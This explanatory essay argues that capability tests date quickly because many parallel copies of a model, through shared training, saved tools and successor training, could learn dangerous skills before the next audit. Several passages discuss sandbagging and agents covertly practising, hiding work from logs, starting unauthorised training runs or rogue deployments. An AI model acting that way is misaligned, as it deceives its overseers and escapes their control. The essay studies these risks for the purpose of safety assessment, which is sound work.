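# How Running Many Copies of an AI Model Could Shorten the Time It Needs to Learn Dangerous Skills

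## What does it mean to say that a model cannot do something dangerous?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has a skill that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run these tests before they release a model. For several years, a low score was their main reason for calling a release safe, because a model that lacks the skill can't do the harm, whoever is using it. But the score only describes the model on the day of the test, and the company may go on training and equipping that model for months afterwards, while many copies of it work inside the company.

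### Weights, copies and thresholds

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model behaves. Developers worry about exfiltration, the copying of weights out of their systems without permission, because a thief could run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards.

An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model. Many instances can run at once from the same weights, much as many people can run the same program. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use OpenAI's millions of GPT-4 instances as their example of a system that a developer operates, and they include the human reviewers and other software around the instances in that system.

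Some of those instances serve customers and others serve the developer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. For example, an engineer who has a new model write training code for its successor is using an internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places internal deployment second of three stages, after research in sealed-off environments and before release to outsiders. The strongest models tend to be used internally first. Companies often use new models to speed up their own AI research before the public has access to them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

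A safety framework is a developer's published plan for handling dangerous skills as they appear. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form as a rule that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company delays development or release if they are not. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.) Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), had reached version 3.3 by May 2026.

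The X in that formula is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must provide stronger safeguards. For example, a model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber attack if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold.

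### The inability argument

When a model is below a threshold, the usual case for its safety is an inability argument, which holds that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) strengthens this claim by adding that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried. Clymer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robber and a diamond. The diamond might be safe because the robber is in jail (an argument from control), because the robber is scrupulously law-abiding (an argument from trustworthiness), or because the robber is an infant who can't walk yet (an argument from inability), in which case the diamond is safe even without a lock.

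Clymer and colleagues set out the argument in more detail, but its core is four steps:

1. Name a harm, such as the theft of the model's own weights, and the ways in which someone (or the model) might bring it about.
2. Name the skills that those ways require, and choose safe "proxy tasks" that any model with the skills could do, so that failing them is a sign that the skills are missing.
3. Test the model on the proxy tasks, making a serious effort to get its best performance.
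4. If it fails, conclude that it lacks the skills and so can't cause the harm.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, developed this into a template for cyber attacks. The work came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable; nuclear operators and airlines have long written them. The template starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down into risk models, each with an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the worked example, a person without technical training uses the model against critical national infrastructure, and the developer has to show that the model can't raise that person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".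 Under the template, developers should start with the easiest harmful scenarios, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The proxy tasks in the template are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must use security skills to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. One advantage is that a machine can mark them. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how real novices and apprentices score on the same exercises using only internet search. Goemans and colleagues also list the ways each step could fail, which they call defeaters. For instance, evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly.

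Most of the difficulty is in the third step. A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, because the testers didn't know how to bring the skill out, or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for repeated rounds of better prompts, tools and fine-tuning (brief further training on examples of the task), ideally until no known method would predictably bring a large improvement. Clymer and colleagues likewise want the model to fail even after training on human demonstrations. The tests also have to be hard enough for the model to fail some of them, because passing them all wouldn't show the upper limit of its ability.

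The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a plain-language companion to the template, describes inability as the implicit argument behind every use of capability tests to show that a system is safe. It adds that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the thresholds. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments strong on practicality and on the assurance they can give, but weak on "scalability", because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would almost certainly have some of the dangerous skills.

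The argument has held up about as well as that rating would suggest. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from around the start of 2025, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year. His prediction was too sweeping. OpenAI can no longer make such an argument about cyber attacks for Astra, but Google was still making one about AI research in October 2026. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's thresholds for automated machine-learning research as not reached.

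### A result with a date

The infant in the analogy can't walk *yet*. The full version of the argument by Clymer and colleagues allows for this by adding a step to the four above. Models must remain unable to do the proxy tasks "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window". The deployment window is the period the safety case is meant to cover, after which somebody has to assess the system again. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that lacks some knowledge of biology when it is tested and picks it up from later training on conversations with experts.

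Other work acknowledges the same gap. Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring, conservative thresholds and a promise to revise the case when circumstances change. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls for a buffer to cover improvements expected during deployment. For models used inside a company, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) requires any claim of incapability to account for gains from post-training and added tools. Post-training is any training after the first large run on text. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards whatever scored well.

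Let $T$ be the threshold, $W$ the number of days that the safety claim has to cover, and $C(t)$ the most that the model could do $t$ days after the test, given some stated effort to improve it. If the model fails the test, we know that $C(0) < T$, but the safety claim requires $C(t) < T$ for every day up to $W$. If $L$ is the first day on which $C(t)$ reaches $T$, the claim requires $L > W$, while the test shows only that $L > 0$.

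When people did all the work of AI research, a company could reasonably assume that a model that had failed a test for a dangerous skill would still lack that skill some months later. A large gain in skill took a project with staff, a budget and a schedule, and the company could test again at the end of it. Christopher Painter, policy director at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and advises developers on their safety frameworks, explained why automated research undermines this assumption in a February 2025 talk to security specialists, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). He recalled that some early frameworks had focused on whether a model could spread and sustain itself on the internet. He had come to see the automation of AI research itself as the more important turning point, because the rate of progress becomes hard to bound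 after it. If a company's systems can improve themselves, he said, it is very difficult "to make any other confident claims about what your AI systems can't do". The company then can't use a failed biology test to rule out that its model could help someone make biological weapons.

Painter's point was about what a developer is entitled to conclude, and he gave no figure for how fast a model would learn anything. But developers have written the same connection into their own rules. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Amazon's threshold for automated AI research lists faster development of weapons and offensive cyber methods as an example of severe risk. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds AI research thresholds in the frameworks of several leading companies, and notes that the European Union's code of practice lists the ability to automate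 AI research as a source of systemic risk.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, raises the serious objection that models become good at what they practise, so their skills outside AI research will improve at the pace of deployment and data collection in the real world. If that's right, a company could automate its research completely and still have a model that is poor at laboratory biology. The objection seems weaker for cyber attacks, which a model can practise on computers, with the results graded automatically. CSET finds no consensus among experts on whether automation will make AI progress accelerate or level off, and doubts that new data will settle the matter, since the two camps interpret the same data through different assumptions. Painter's statement is therefore best read as meaning that we lack a bound on the pace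 of progress, which could still turn out to be slow.

It also means that the other inability findings now depend heavily on the finding that a model can't do AI research. As long as it can't, its other skills should grow at roughly the familiar pace. But this finding is hard to make with confidence. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report that rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

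### Has it, could gain it, could gain it unnoticed

Someone who says that a model "cannot" carry out a cyber attack may mean any of three things: that it doesn't have the skill now, that it couldn't gain the skill even if someone directed the effort, or that it couldn't gain the skill without anyone noticing. People often confuse these claims, but the evidence for each is different.

Whether the model has the skill now is a question about present capability, meaning what it can do when tested today with good prompting and tools. No learning comes into it, so nobody has to direct any; an ordinary user with access would be enough. Capability tests address this claim and, strictly speaking, only this one. (The line is a little blurred, since testers who fine-tune a model are already teaching it something.)

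Whether the model could gain the skill through a directed effort depends on what the company could do if it chose. The company owns the weights and the computers, and it may have good reasons to proceed, such as building a product that finds security flaws for defenders. A test score is little evidence of this, and the relevant evidence would be a training experiment or an estimate based on the results of similar efforts.

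A model could gain the skill without the company noticing if an insider or the model itself directed the learning. An employee might divert some of the company's computing power to a private project, or instances doing research might set up their own practice, build their own tools and keep this out of the logs. The evidence on this is as much about monitoring as about skill. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and judged that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust. A covert training effort would have to stay hidden for as long as the learning took, and would probably use a good deal of computing power, so the finding suggests that unnoticed learning was possible in principle but hard at that date.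 OpenAI has since said that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

The three claims have a useful order. A secret effort will rarely have more computing power, data or freedom than the company's own. If the company, working openly, couldn't bring a model to a given level within a month, an insider or the model itself almost certainly couldn't either. A secret effort therefore takes at least as long as an open, well-funded one, and the time the open one needs is much easier to estimate.

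### Reachable capability and learning time

The estimate needs two more terms. Reachable capability is what a model could do after a stated amount of further training, tool-building and time. Without a stated amount, almost any skill is eventually reachable, so calling a skill reachable would be meaningless. Learning time, the $L$ in the inequality above, is the calendar time from the start of a focused effort until the model reaches a stated level of skill.

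Suppose that two models each score 30% on a set of cyber exercises where the threshold is 60%. The first would need ten days of focused effort to reach it, and the second would need ten months. Their test results are the same, but a promise that the model will stay safe for the next quarter would hold only for the second. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to show a margin of safety, which is the gap between the hardest task the model can manage and a truly dangerous one. But this gap measures difficulty, and nobody can convert it into days without knowing how fast the model learns.

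The time that a focused effort by many copies of a model would take to reach a dangerous level in cyber attack, exfiltration or biology depends on how much work the copies can do, how well they pass on what they learn, and how much of the learning consists of serial steps. Extra copies can't shorten serial steps, because each must wait for the result of an earlier one. The total time can be compared with the years human experts take to acquire the same skills, and with the audit interval, which is the time between two scheduled assessments of a model or its developer. A skill that takes less time to learn than the audit interval can appear and be in use before the next assessment.

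## How many copies can a developer run, and how much work is that?

A company that has just trained a large model nearly always has enough computers to run a great many copies of it. During training, thousands of chips work at the same time to process enormous amounts of text and adjust the model's weights. When training ends, the company can use the same chips to run the finished model. The size of the training run therefore gives a rough minimum for the number of copies the company can run.

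### Steinhardt's estimate

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, put numbers on this in 2023. He started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. His unit was the forward pass, the calculation by which a model produces its next token (a word or a piece of one). Training GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and one forward pass takes about $3.5 \times 10^{11}$, so the computing power that went into training could instead have produced

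$$\frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{3.5 \times 10^{11}} \approx 9 \times 10^{11} \text{ forward passes.}$$

To convert this into human thinking time, Steinhardt used a published estimate that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 500 tokens a minute at 1.33 tokens a word. Producing $9 \times 10^{11}$ tokens at that speed takes 1.8 billion minutes, or about 3,400 years. The computing power that trained GPT-3 could therefore have run about 3,400 copies of it for a year, each at the speed of human thought.

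The speed of human thought is the least reliable estimate here. The same research found that people think in flashes, which come to about 4,200 words a minute when written out as full sentences. At that speed, the 3,400 years become about 300. Steinhardt preferred 380 words a minute because it is close to reading and listening speeds. That is reasonable, but this choice alone could make his results ten times too high.

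For 2030, Steinhardt assumed a training run of $10^{28}$ operations, about 33,000 times the size of GPT-3's. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing training computation between a bigger model and more data, both grow with the square root of the computation, so the 2030 model would be about 180 times as large as GPT-3. Each copy would take 180 times as much computation to run, but 33,000 times as much would be available, so the human-speed years would grow about 180-fold, to 620,000. GPT-3 was also four times larger than the rule recommends, so it took more computation to run than it needed to, and allowing for this raises the figure to 2.5 million. He lowered this to 1.8 million years, mainly because developers might run short of text to train on, and gave a range of 0.4 to 10 million.

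If the training run lasts no longer than 1.2 years, chips that can do 1.8 million years of work in that time can run 1.5 million copies at once. Steinhardt checked this against demand, since a company that serves a million users at once must already be able to run a million copies. He judged that a million copies could learn in parallel at human speed, gaining 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning a day (a million days is closer to 2,700 years). This estimate holds only if the copies can pool what they learn.

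Each of these years is 8,760 hours of work, without sleep or weekends, compared with about 2,000 hours in a normal working year. Steinhardt also expected the copies to work at five times human speed, so 1.8 million of them would finish the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. It would take about 40 million people working full time to do as much in that time, which is more than all the software engineers in the world.

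### Two corrections

Steinhardt pointed out that a developer can spread a copy over more chips, replacing $k^3$ copies with one that runs $k^2$ times faster. With $k = 5$, one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125 copies, and total output falls to a fifth. He applied this rule to his 2030 model and concluded that 360,000 copies running at 125 times human speed could each do a year's work in three days.

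A commenter on Steinhardt's estimate reported that Tom Davidson, who models how quickly AI progress could accelerate, had found a mistake in it. The number of copies had to be much smaller, or the company would be getting computing power for free. Steinhardt's own rule gives 1.8 million divided by 125, or 14,400 copies. Even if the extra speed caused no loss of efficiency, the company could run only 72,000.

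The corrected number matters for learning time because some learning consists of steps that must be done in order. A developer can shorten a long chain of reasoning by running fewer, faster copies, but in this example that reduces the total work by four-fifths. Thinking faster also doesn't help a copy that is waiting for a program to finish or for cells to grow in a laboratory.

The other objection concerns what Steinhardt meant by learning. One of his examples was a chatbot that serves millions of users and learns something from every conversation. Another commenter replied that this is nothing like how people learn. Someone who studies a subject for years looks for gaps in their own knowledge, follows a question for months and connects things that seemed unrelated. A model that answers queries does none of this, and the problem is worse because users mostly ask about things they expect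 it to do well. The commenter objected only to measuring this learning in "human-equivalent years" and didn't claim that the model would learn little.

This objection seems right for a chatbot, but it is weaker for a focused effort to teach a model one skill, because the developer can choose exercises that the model fails. Even then, a model may learn much less from an hour of practice than a person does, or possibly more. So Steinhardt's figure of 2,500 years a day is better read as an amount of experience than of learning.

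### What Anthropic was running in August 2026

Steinhardt estimated how many copies a developer could run, but developers say much less about how many they do run. Anthropic has given the clearest figure. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a proposal for regular public figures on how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee them and where the computing power goes. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary gives the figure as "over 30,000" in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. An agent is an instance with tools, such as the ability to run programs, that works through a task in many steps.

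The count covers one platform and leaves out the copies that serve customers, so Anthropic could almost certainly run more. Steinhardt guessed in 2023 that the computing power used to train GPT-4 was worth 130,000 years of human-speed work. If that training run also lasted at most 1.2 years, OpenAI could have run at least 108,000 copies of GPT-4 at once. But this assumes each copy produces 500 tokens a minute, and an agent that reads long files and reasons at length needs far more computing power. A fair guess is that a leading developer in 2026 could run tens of thousands to several hundred thousand agents at once, depending on what other work it is willing to stop.

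There is little other evidence on how many copies developers run. OpenAI describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and reports that total usage is growing rapidly. Anthropic showed METR's evaluators its spending on agents over time while they were preparing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

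Suppose, then, that 30,000 agents run day and night for four weeks:

$$30{,}000 \times 24 \times 28 = 20{,}160{,}000 \text{ agent-hours.}$$

Divided by a working year of 2,000 hours, this comes to about 10,000 working years. A single day comes to 360 working years, as much as nine people do in careers of forty years each. The same conversion puts Steinhardt's figures on a common scale:

| Copies running at once | Round-the-clock years per day | Working years in 28 days |
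|---|---|---|
| 3,400 (GPT-3's training computation, spread over a year) | 9 | 1,100 |
| 30,000 (Anthropic's most-used platform, August 2026) | 82 | 10,100 |
| 1,000,000 (Steinhardt's projection for 2030) | 2,740 | 336,000 |

The running agents seem to have been busy rather than sitting idle. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If those decisions came from the same 30,000 agents, each made about 45 an hour, or one every 80 seconds. They may still not have been getting much done.

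The cost would be high but affordable for a large developer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a research project from April 2026 in which nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or about $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, 30,000 agents would cost about $16 million a day and $450 million over four weeks. Routine coding agents may well cost less, because the agents in that project also ran experiments.

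### Why the practice would amount to less

In four weeks, this group of agents could get at most 10,000 working years of practice, if an hour of an agent's work is worth no more than an hour of a person's. The company could raise this limit by adding agents, but several things would keep the actual amount well below it.

Most obviously, the agents already write code and run experiments for Anthropic's next models, and the company would have to stop that work to have all of them practise one skill. A smaller effort is easier to imagine. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety took about 12% of the computing power for research carried out by AI in a sample week in July. If a company gave a single dangerous skill the same share of its agents, 3,600 of them would put in about 1,200 working years in four weeks. That is much less than all the agents could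 do, but still more than most human teams could manage in a decade.

Agents may also work faster than people, which would make the ceiling too low. One version of GPT-4 produced about 3,000 tokens a minute soon after its release, six times Steinhardt's rate for human thought, and later slowed to about 1,200. An agent that writes several times faster than a person thinks could do more than one human hour of work in an hour. But models tend to use more words than people to make the same point, and agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run. Nobody has published a conversion rate for Anthropic's agents, so counting one agent-hour as one human hour is only a convention.

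Reliability probably matters more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but acknowledges large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent that chooses a poor approach can waste days on it, and a thousand agents with the same weights may well make the same choice.

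People therefore still have to direct much of the work. By Anthropic's measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It was not working fully autonomously in any area measured. Steinhardt had guessed that his 2030 model would run for several human-equivalent days before a person needed to reset or redirect it, which at five times human speed means every few hours. If 30,000 agents needed a person's attention that often, the company would run out of people long before it ran out of chips. Exercises that a machine can mark reduce this problem, since the agents can find out whether they have succeeded without asking a person.

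METR's assessment, whose main conclusions the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), gives some idea of how much all this work achieves. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Staff told METR that the gain came mainly from agents assisting people and much less from agents working alone. A doubling is a very large effect for a company to see within a year, but it is much less than one would expect from hiring 30,000 capable researchers, unless extra researchers quickly stop being useful. Such diminishing returns could explain part of the gap, so unreliable agents may not be the whole explanation.

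Finally, agents need the same chips as training. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their computing power. In their invented example, 64% goes to research that makes models more capable, 21% goes to serving customers, 7% sits idle, and the rest goes to safeguards and other research. The 64% has to cover training runs, experiments and the internal agents that support them. A company that wants more agents must delay some of that work, turn customers away or buy more chips.

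The competition for chips is even more direct when a company is teaching a model a skill, because reinforcement learning needs chips both to run the copies and to adjust the weights afterwards. If the company gave every chip to the copies that were practising, it would have none left to train the model on what they had done.

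## How do copies share what they learn, and when do more copies stop helping?

Solving a hard exercise doesn't change the model's weights, so after one copy solves it, the next copy is no better at it. For thousands of copies to gain a skill that none of them had at the start, what one copy learns has to reach the others. Training can update the weights that all the copies use, the copies can leave notes and tools for each other, or they can do research that helps train a better successor.

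### Many attempts, no improvement

A large number of attempts can look like learning when no copy has improved. Suppose a copy has one chance in a thousand of solving a certain kind of problem. If $N$ copies try independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^N,$$

which comes to 63% for 1,000 copies and more than 99.99% for 10,000. The company gets its solution. But each copy still has one chance in a thousand at the next problem of the same kind, so the company has to pay for thousands of attempts all over again. This is parallel search.

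Parallel search still matters for safety, because someone who needs only one success may not care whether the model improved. They do need a way to tell which attempt succeeded, which is easy when a machine can check the answer and can be very hard otherwise. The search also depends on the copies failing for different reasons. The one chance in a thousand might be an average, with copies solving half of the problems once in 500 attempts and never solving the other half. In that case, 10,000 copies would still solve only half of the problems.

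### Updating the weights that all copies share

The most direct way to turn attempts into skill is reinforcement learning on shared weights. After a program scores an attempt, the training software calculates a gradient, which lists a small change to each weight that would make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The software averages the gradients from a batch of attempts, updates the weights once, and loads the new weights into every copy, so each copy benefits from exercises it never attempted.

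OpenAI did this on a very large scale in 2018 and 2019 to train OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), one set of machines played the game, mostly with the current version of the system on both sides, and streamed the results to up to 1,536 graphics chips. These chips averaged their gradients and updated the weights about every two seconds, and the machines playing the game fetched new weights roughly once a minute. In April 2019 OpenAI Five became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport.

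By then, according to OpenAI, the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. It averaged 250 years a day over 180 days of training, and the rest of the ten months was lost to restarts and returns to earlier versions.

The 45,000 years of play come to about 394 million hours, about 40,000 times as many as a person who has practised for 10,000 hours. The copies learned very little from each hour and made up for it by playing many more hours, which was possible because the game runs entirely on computers. OpenAI warned that needing this much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation.

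Averaging works well only if the attempts come from nearly the latest weights. At first, OpenAI's machines finished a whole game before sending the results, which could be several hours old by the time the chips used them. By then the weights had changed thousands of times, and Berner and colleagues found that gradients from such old play were often useless or even destructive. Play that was only a few minutes out of date slowed training significantly, and using the same play two or three times could halve the speed of training. With this method, then, a company has to train on the copies' practice almost as soon as they produce it, so it can't stockpile practice for later.

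For a language model working on long tasks, the loop is much slower. The essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, estimates that this kind of training yields roughly one bit of learning per attempted task, because the only feedback is whether the model succeeded. That rate is tolerable when tasks take minutes, but with month-long projects, a single copy would yield only about one bit a month. Running 30,000 copies on 30,000 projects at once would supply far more information for each update, but the first update would still come after a month.

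According to the same essay, copies probably could not learn separately for a long time and then merge what they had learned. Training on accountancy and training on therapy would move the weights in different directions, and combining the two might not produce a model good at either. This concern seems fair for copies that train separately for months. OpenAI Five avoided the problem because its copies returned to common weights about every minute, and a focused effort on one skill could do the same.

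The improvement is permanent because it is in the weights. Changing the weights requires many chips and permission to write to the file, so people at the company normally decide when a training run starts. After a workshop with 20 experts, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) recommended in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that developers have tools to detect an agent starting a training run without permission.

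### Leaving notes and tools

Copies can also share what they learn without changing their weights. An agent that gets a difficult program to work can save it in a shared folder with a page of instructions, and every other agent can use it minutes later. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) counts such additions as progress in AI software, since the "scaffolding" around a model can let it solve problems it couldn't solve alone.

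Saved files last as long as someone keeps them, but they help only the copies that use them. They also need very little approval, because an agent must be able to save files to do its ordinary work. It may therefore be able to leave something useful for the next agent without anyone deciding whether to allow it.

Notes preserve some kinds of knowledge much better than others. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* says that a programmer who completes one part of a large project gains, besides the code, a better understanding of the problem, perhaps a handy way of testing, and small hints that may later add up to a new approach. An agent that does the same work and then loses its memory passes on none of this. Good notes would save some of it, but reading them uses up part of a copy's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Thousands of copies working for weeks could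 also write far more than any one of them could read. A finished tool is easier to share, because a copy can run it without understanding how it works.

This makes the model harder to test. If two companies had identical weights, but only one had agents that had spent six weeks building tools, that company would have the more capable system. Testers who ran the model without those tools would miss the difference.

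### Training a successor

Copies can also do the work of AI researchers. They can write practice tasks and the programs that grade them, run post-training on a new version of the model, test the result and plan the next round.

Much of the skill is in choosing tasks of the right difficulty. Li, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent trained a model on mathematics in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). Their method makes several attempts at each problem and rewards those that do better than the group. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from the comparison. They therefore removed problems that the model always or never solved, and favoured those that it solved about half the time. A model needs harder problems as it improves, and agents could supply them around the clock.

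OpenAI Five gives an idea of how much time agents could save by doing the engineering. During its ten months of training, OpenAI's staff kept changing the code, the rules of play and the design of the network, and carried the old weights over more than twenty times. They then trained a second system from scratch with the final setup. It took two months and about a fifth of the computing power, and it went on to win over 98% of its games against the original. So most of the ten months was spent finding out how to train the system. Agents that could do this engineering well would shorten the longest part of the project, although they would still have to run experiments to learn which changes helped.

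Clymer, Duan and colleagues describe two ways such a process might reinforce itself, both of which they call speculative. Agents might improve AI algorithms and so become better at improving them. Or the learning method might stay fixed while a model generates training data, trains on it and becomes better at generating it.

A round of this work produces new weights, along with tasks, marking programs and code that the company can reuse. In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or another system without explicit human approval and assistance, but Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. For example, someone may approve a run to improve the model's programming without having read the thousands of tasks that agents wrote for it.

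Each round also takes much longer than a weight update or a new note. Eth and Davidson warn that training each new generation of AI could take months, though they expect better algorithms to speed up both training and experiments. Post-training an existing model on tasks that are already good should be quicker, perhaps taking days or weeks.

### How many attempts are worth averaging

Suppose a company has good tasks and its copies all update the same weights. More copies mean a larger batch, which gives a more accurate average gradient. But the gains in accuracy diminish, as in an opinion poll, where asking 100,000 voters tells you little more than asking 10,000. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out the batch size at which this begins to matter. When batches are small, the average is mostly noise, and doubling the batch nearly halves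 the number of updates needed. When batches are very large, two random batches give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch wastes nearly all of the extra work.

The changeover happens around the critical batch size, $B_{\text{crit}}$. Let $S_{\min}$ be the smallest number of updates that could reach a given level of skill, and $E_{\min}$ the smallest number of examples. With batches of size $B$, their model gives

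$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right).$$

| Batch size, as a multiple of $B_{\text{crit}}$ | Updates, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Updates happen one after another, so their number determines the calendar time. A company that raises its batch size from ten to a hundred times the critical size needs ten times as many copies but saves about 8% of the time.

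The OpenAI Five team tested this early in training and found that a batch eight times as large reached the same skill in 2.5 times fewer updates. A formula in *Two Clocks* (2026) makes it possible to work backwards to the critical batch size. If a batch of $8B$ needs $R$ times as many examples as a batch of $B$, then

$$B_{\text{crit}} = \frac{(8 - R)\,B}{R - 1}.$$

Here $R$ is $8/2.5 = 3.2$, and the smaller batch was about 123,000 time steps, so the critical size is around 270,000. The larger batch was nearly four times that, so even an unlimited number of extra machines would have made this stage of training only about 27% faster than it was with the larger batch. Berner and colleagues suspected that large batches would help more later in training, when the remaining problems were harder. They also hadn't adjusted the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) for each batch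 size, which probably made the large batches seem less effective.

Li and colleagues did make that adjustment, for a language model learning mathematics. From 64 to 1,024 problems per batch, each doubling of the batch roughly halved the number of updates needed. The model made eight attempts at each problem, so the largest of these batches used 8,192 attempts per update. The pattern no longer held at 2,048 and 4,096 problems. If 30,000 copies each contributed one attempt to every update, the batch would be well beyond the range in which doubling it roughly halved the number of updates. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar plateau when training a model to detect posts that break a platform's rules. At a fixed level of precision, the share of such posts that the model caught rose from 18% with batches of 128 to 81% with batches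 of 1,024. It was 85% with batches of both 2,048 and 4,096.

These numbers come from particular models and tasks, and the limit could be much higher for harder skills. McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical size grows as a model improves, and expected it to be larger for complex tasks. On this basis, OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) predicted that ever larger batches would become useful. The limit is also hard to measure. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) objects that the usual estimate, based on the noise in the gradients, needs strong assumptions, and measures the limit directly instead. Their institute, Ai2, reports that it enlarged the batch during training and got a small language model to the same level as before with 43% fewer updates. The model was trained on ordinary text, but the result shows that developers can reduce the number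 of successive updates with better methods as well as with more copies.

### What more training buys

The critical batch size describes how fast a company can get through a training run, and says nothing about how much skill the run will produce. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of tasks that a model solves to an S-shaped curve. The score rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. As *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes it, the score after an amount of computation $C$ is

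$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to get halfway there, and $B$ (here an exponent, unrelated to batch size) sets how steep the curve is. More copies can bring a model to the ceiling sooner. Getting past it probably takes different tasks or a better training method, which is a job for research.

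Most training runs stop long before the ceiling. For these runs, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* gives a simpler rule in which the score rises with the logarithm of the computation, so each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. If a doubling adds five points, going from 30% to 60% takes six doublings, or 64 times as much computation.

Both rules fit past results very well, but they are less useful for forecasting. In mathematics, they gave highly reliable predictions for up to twice the computation already used. In coding and planning, the predictions varied more. A developer that has trained a model for a week can therefore make a decent guess about a second week of the same training. It has much less basis for predicting the results of a sudden effort ten or a hundred times as large, which is the case that matters most for a promise about future safety.

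### Steps that have to wait

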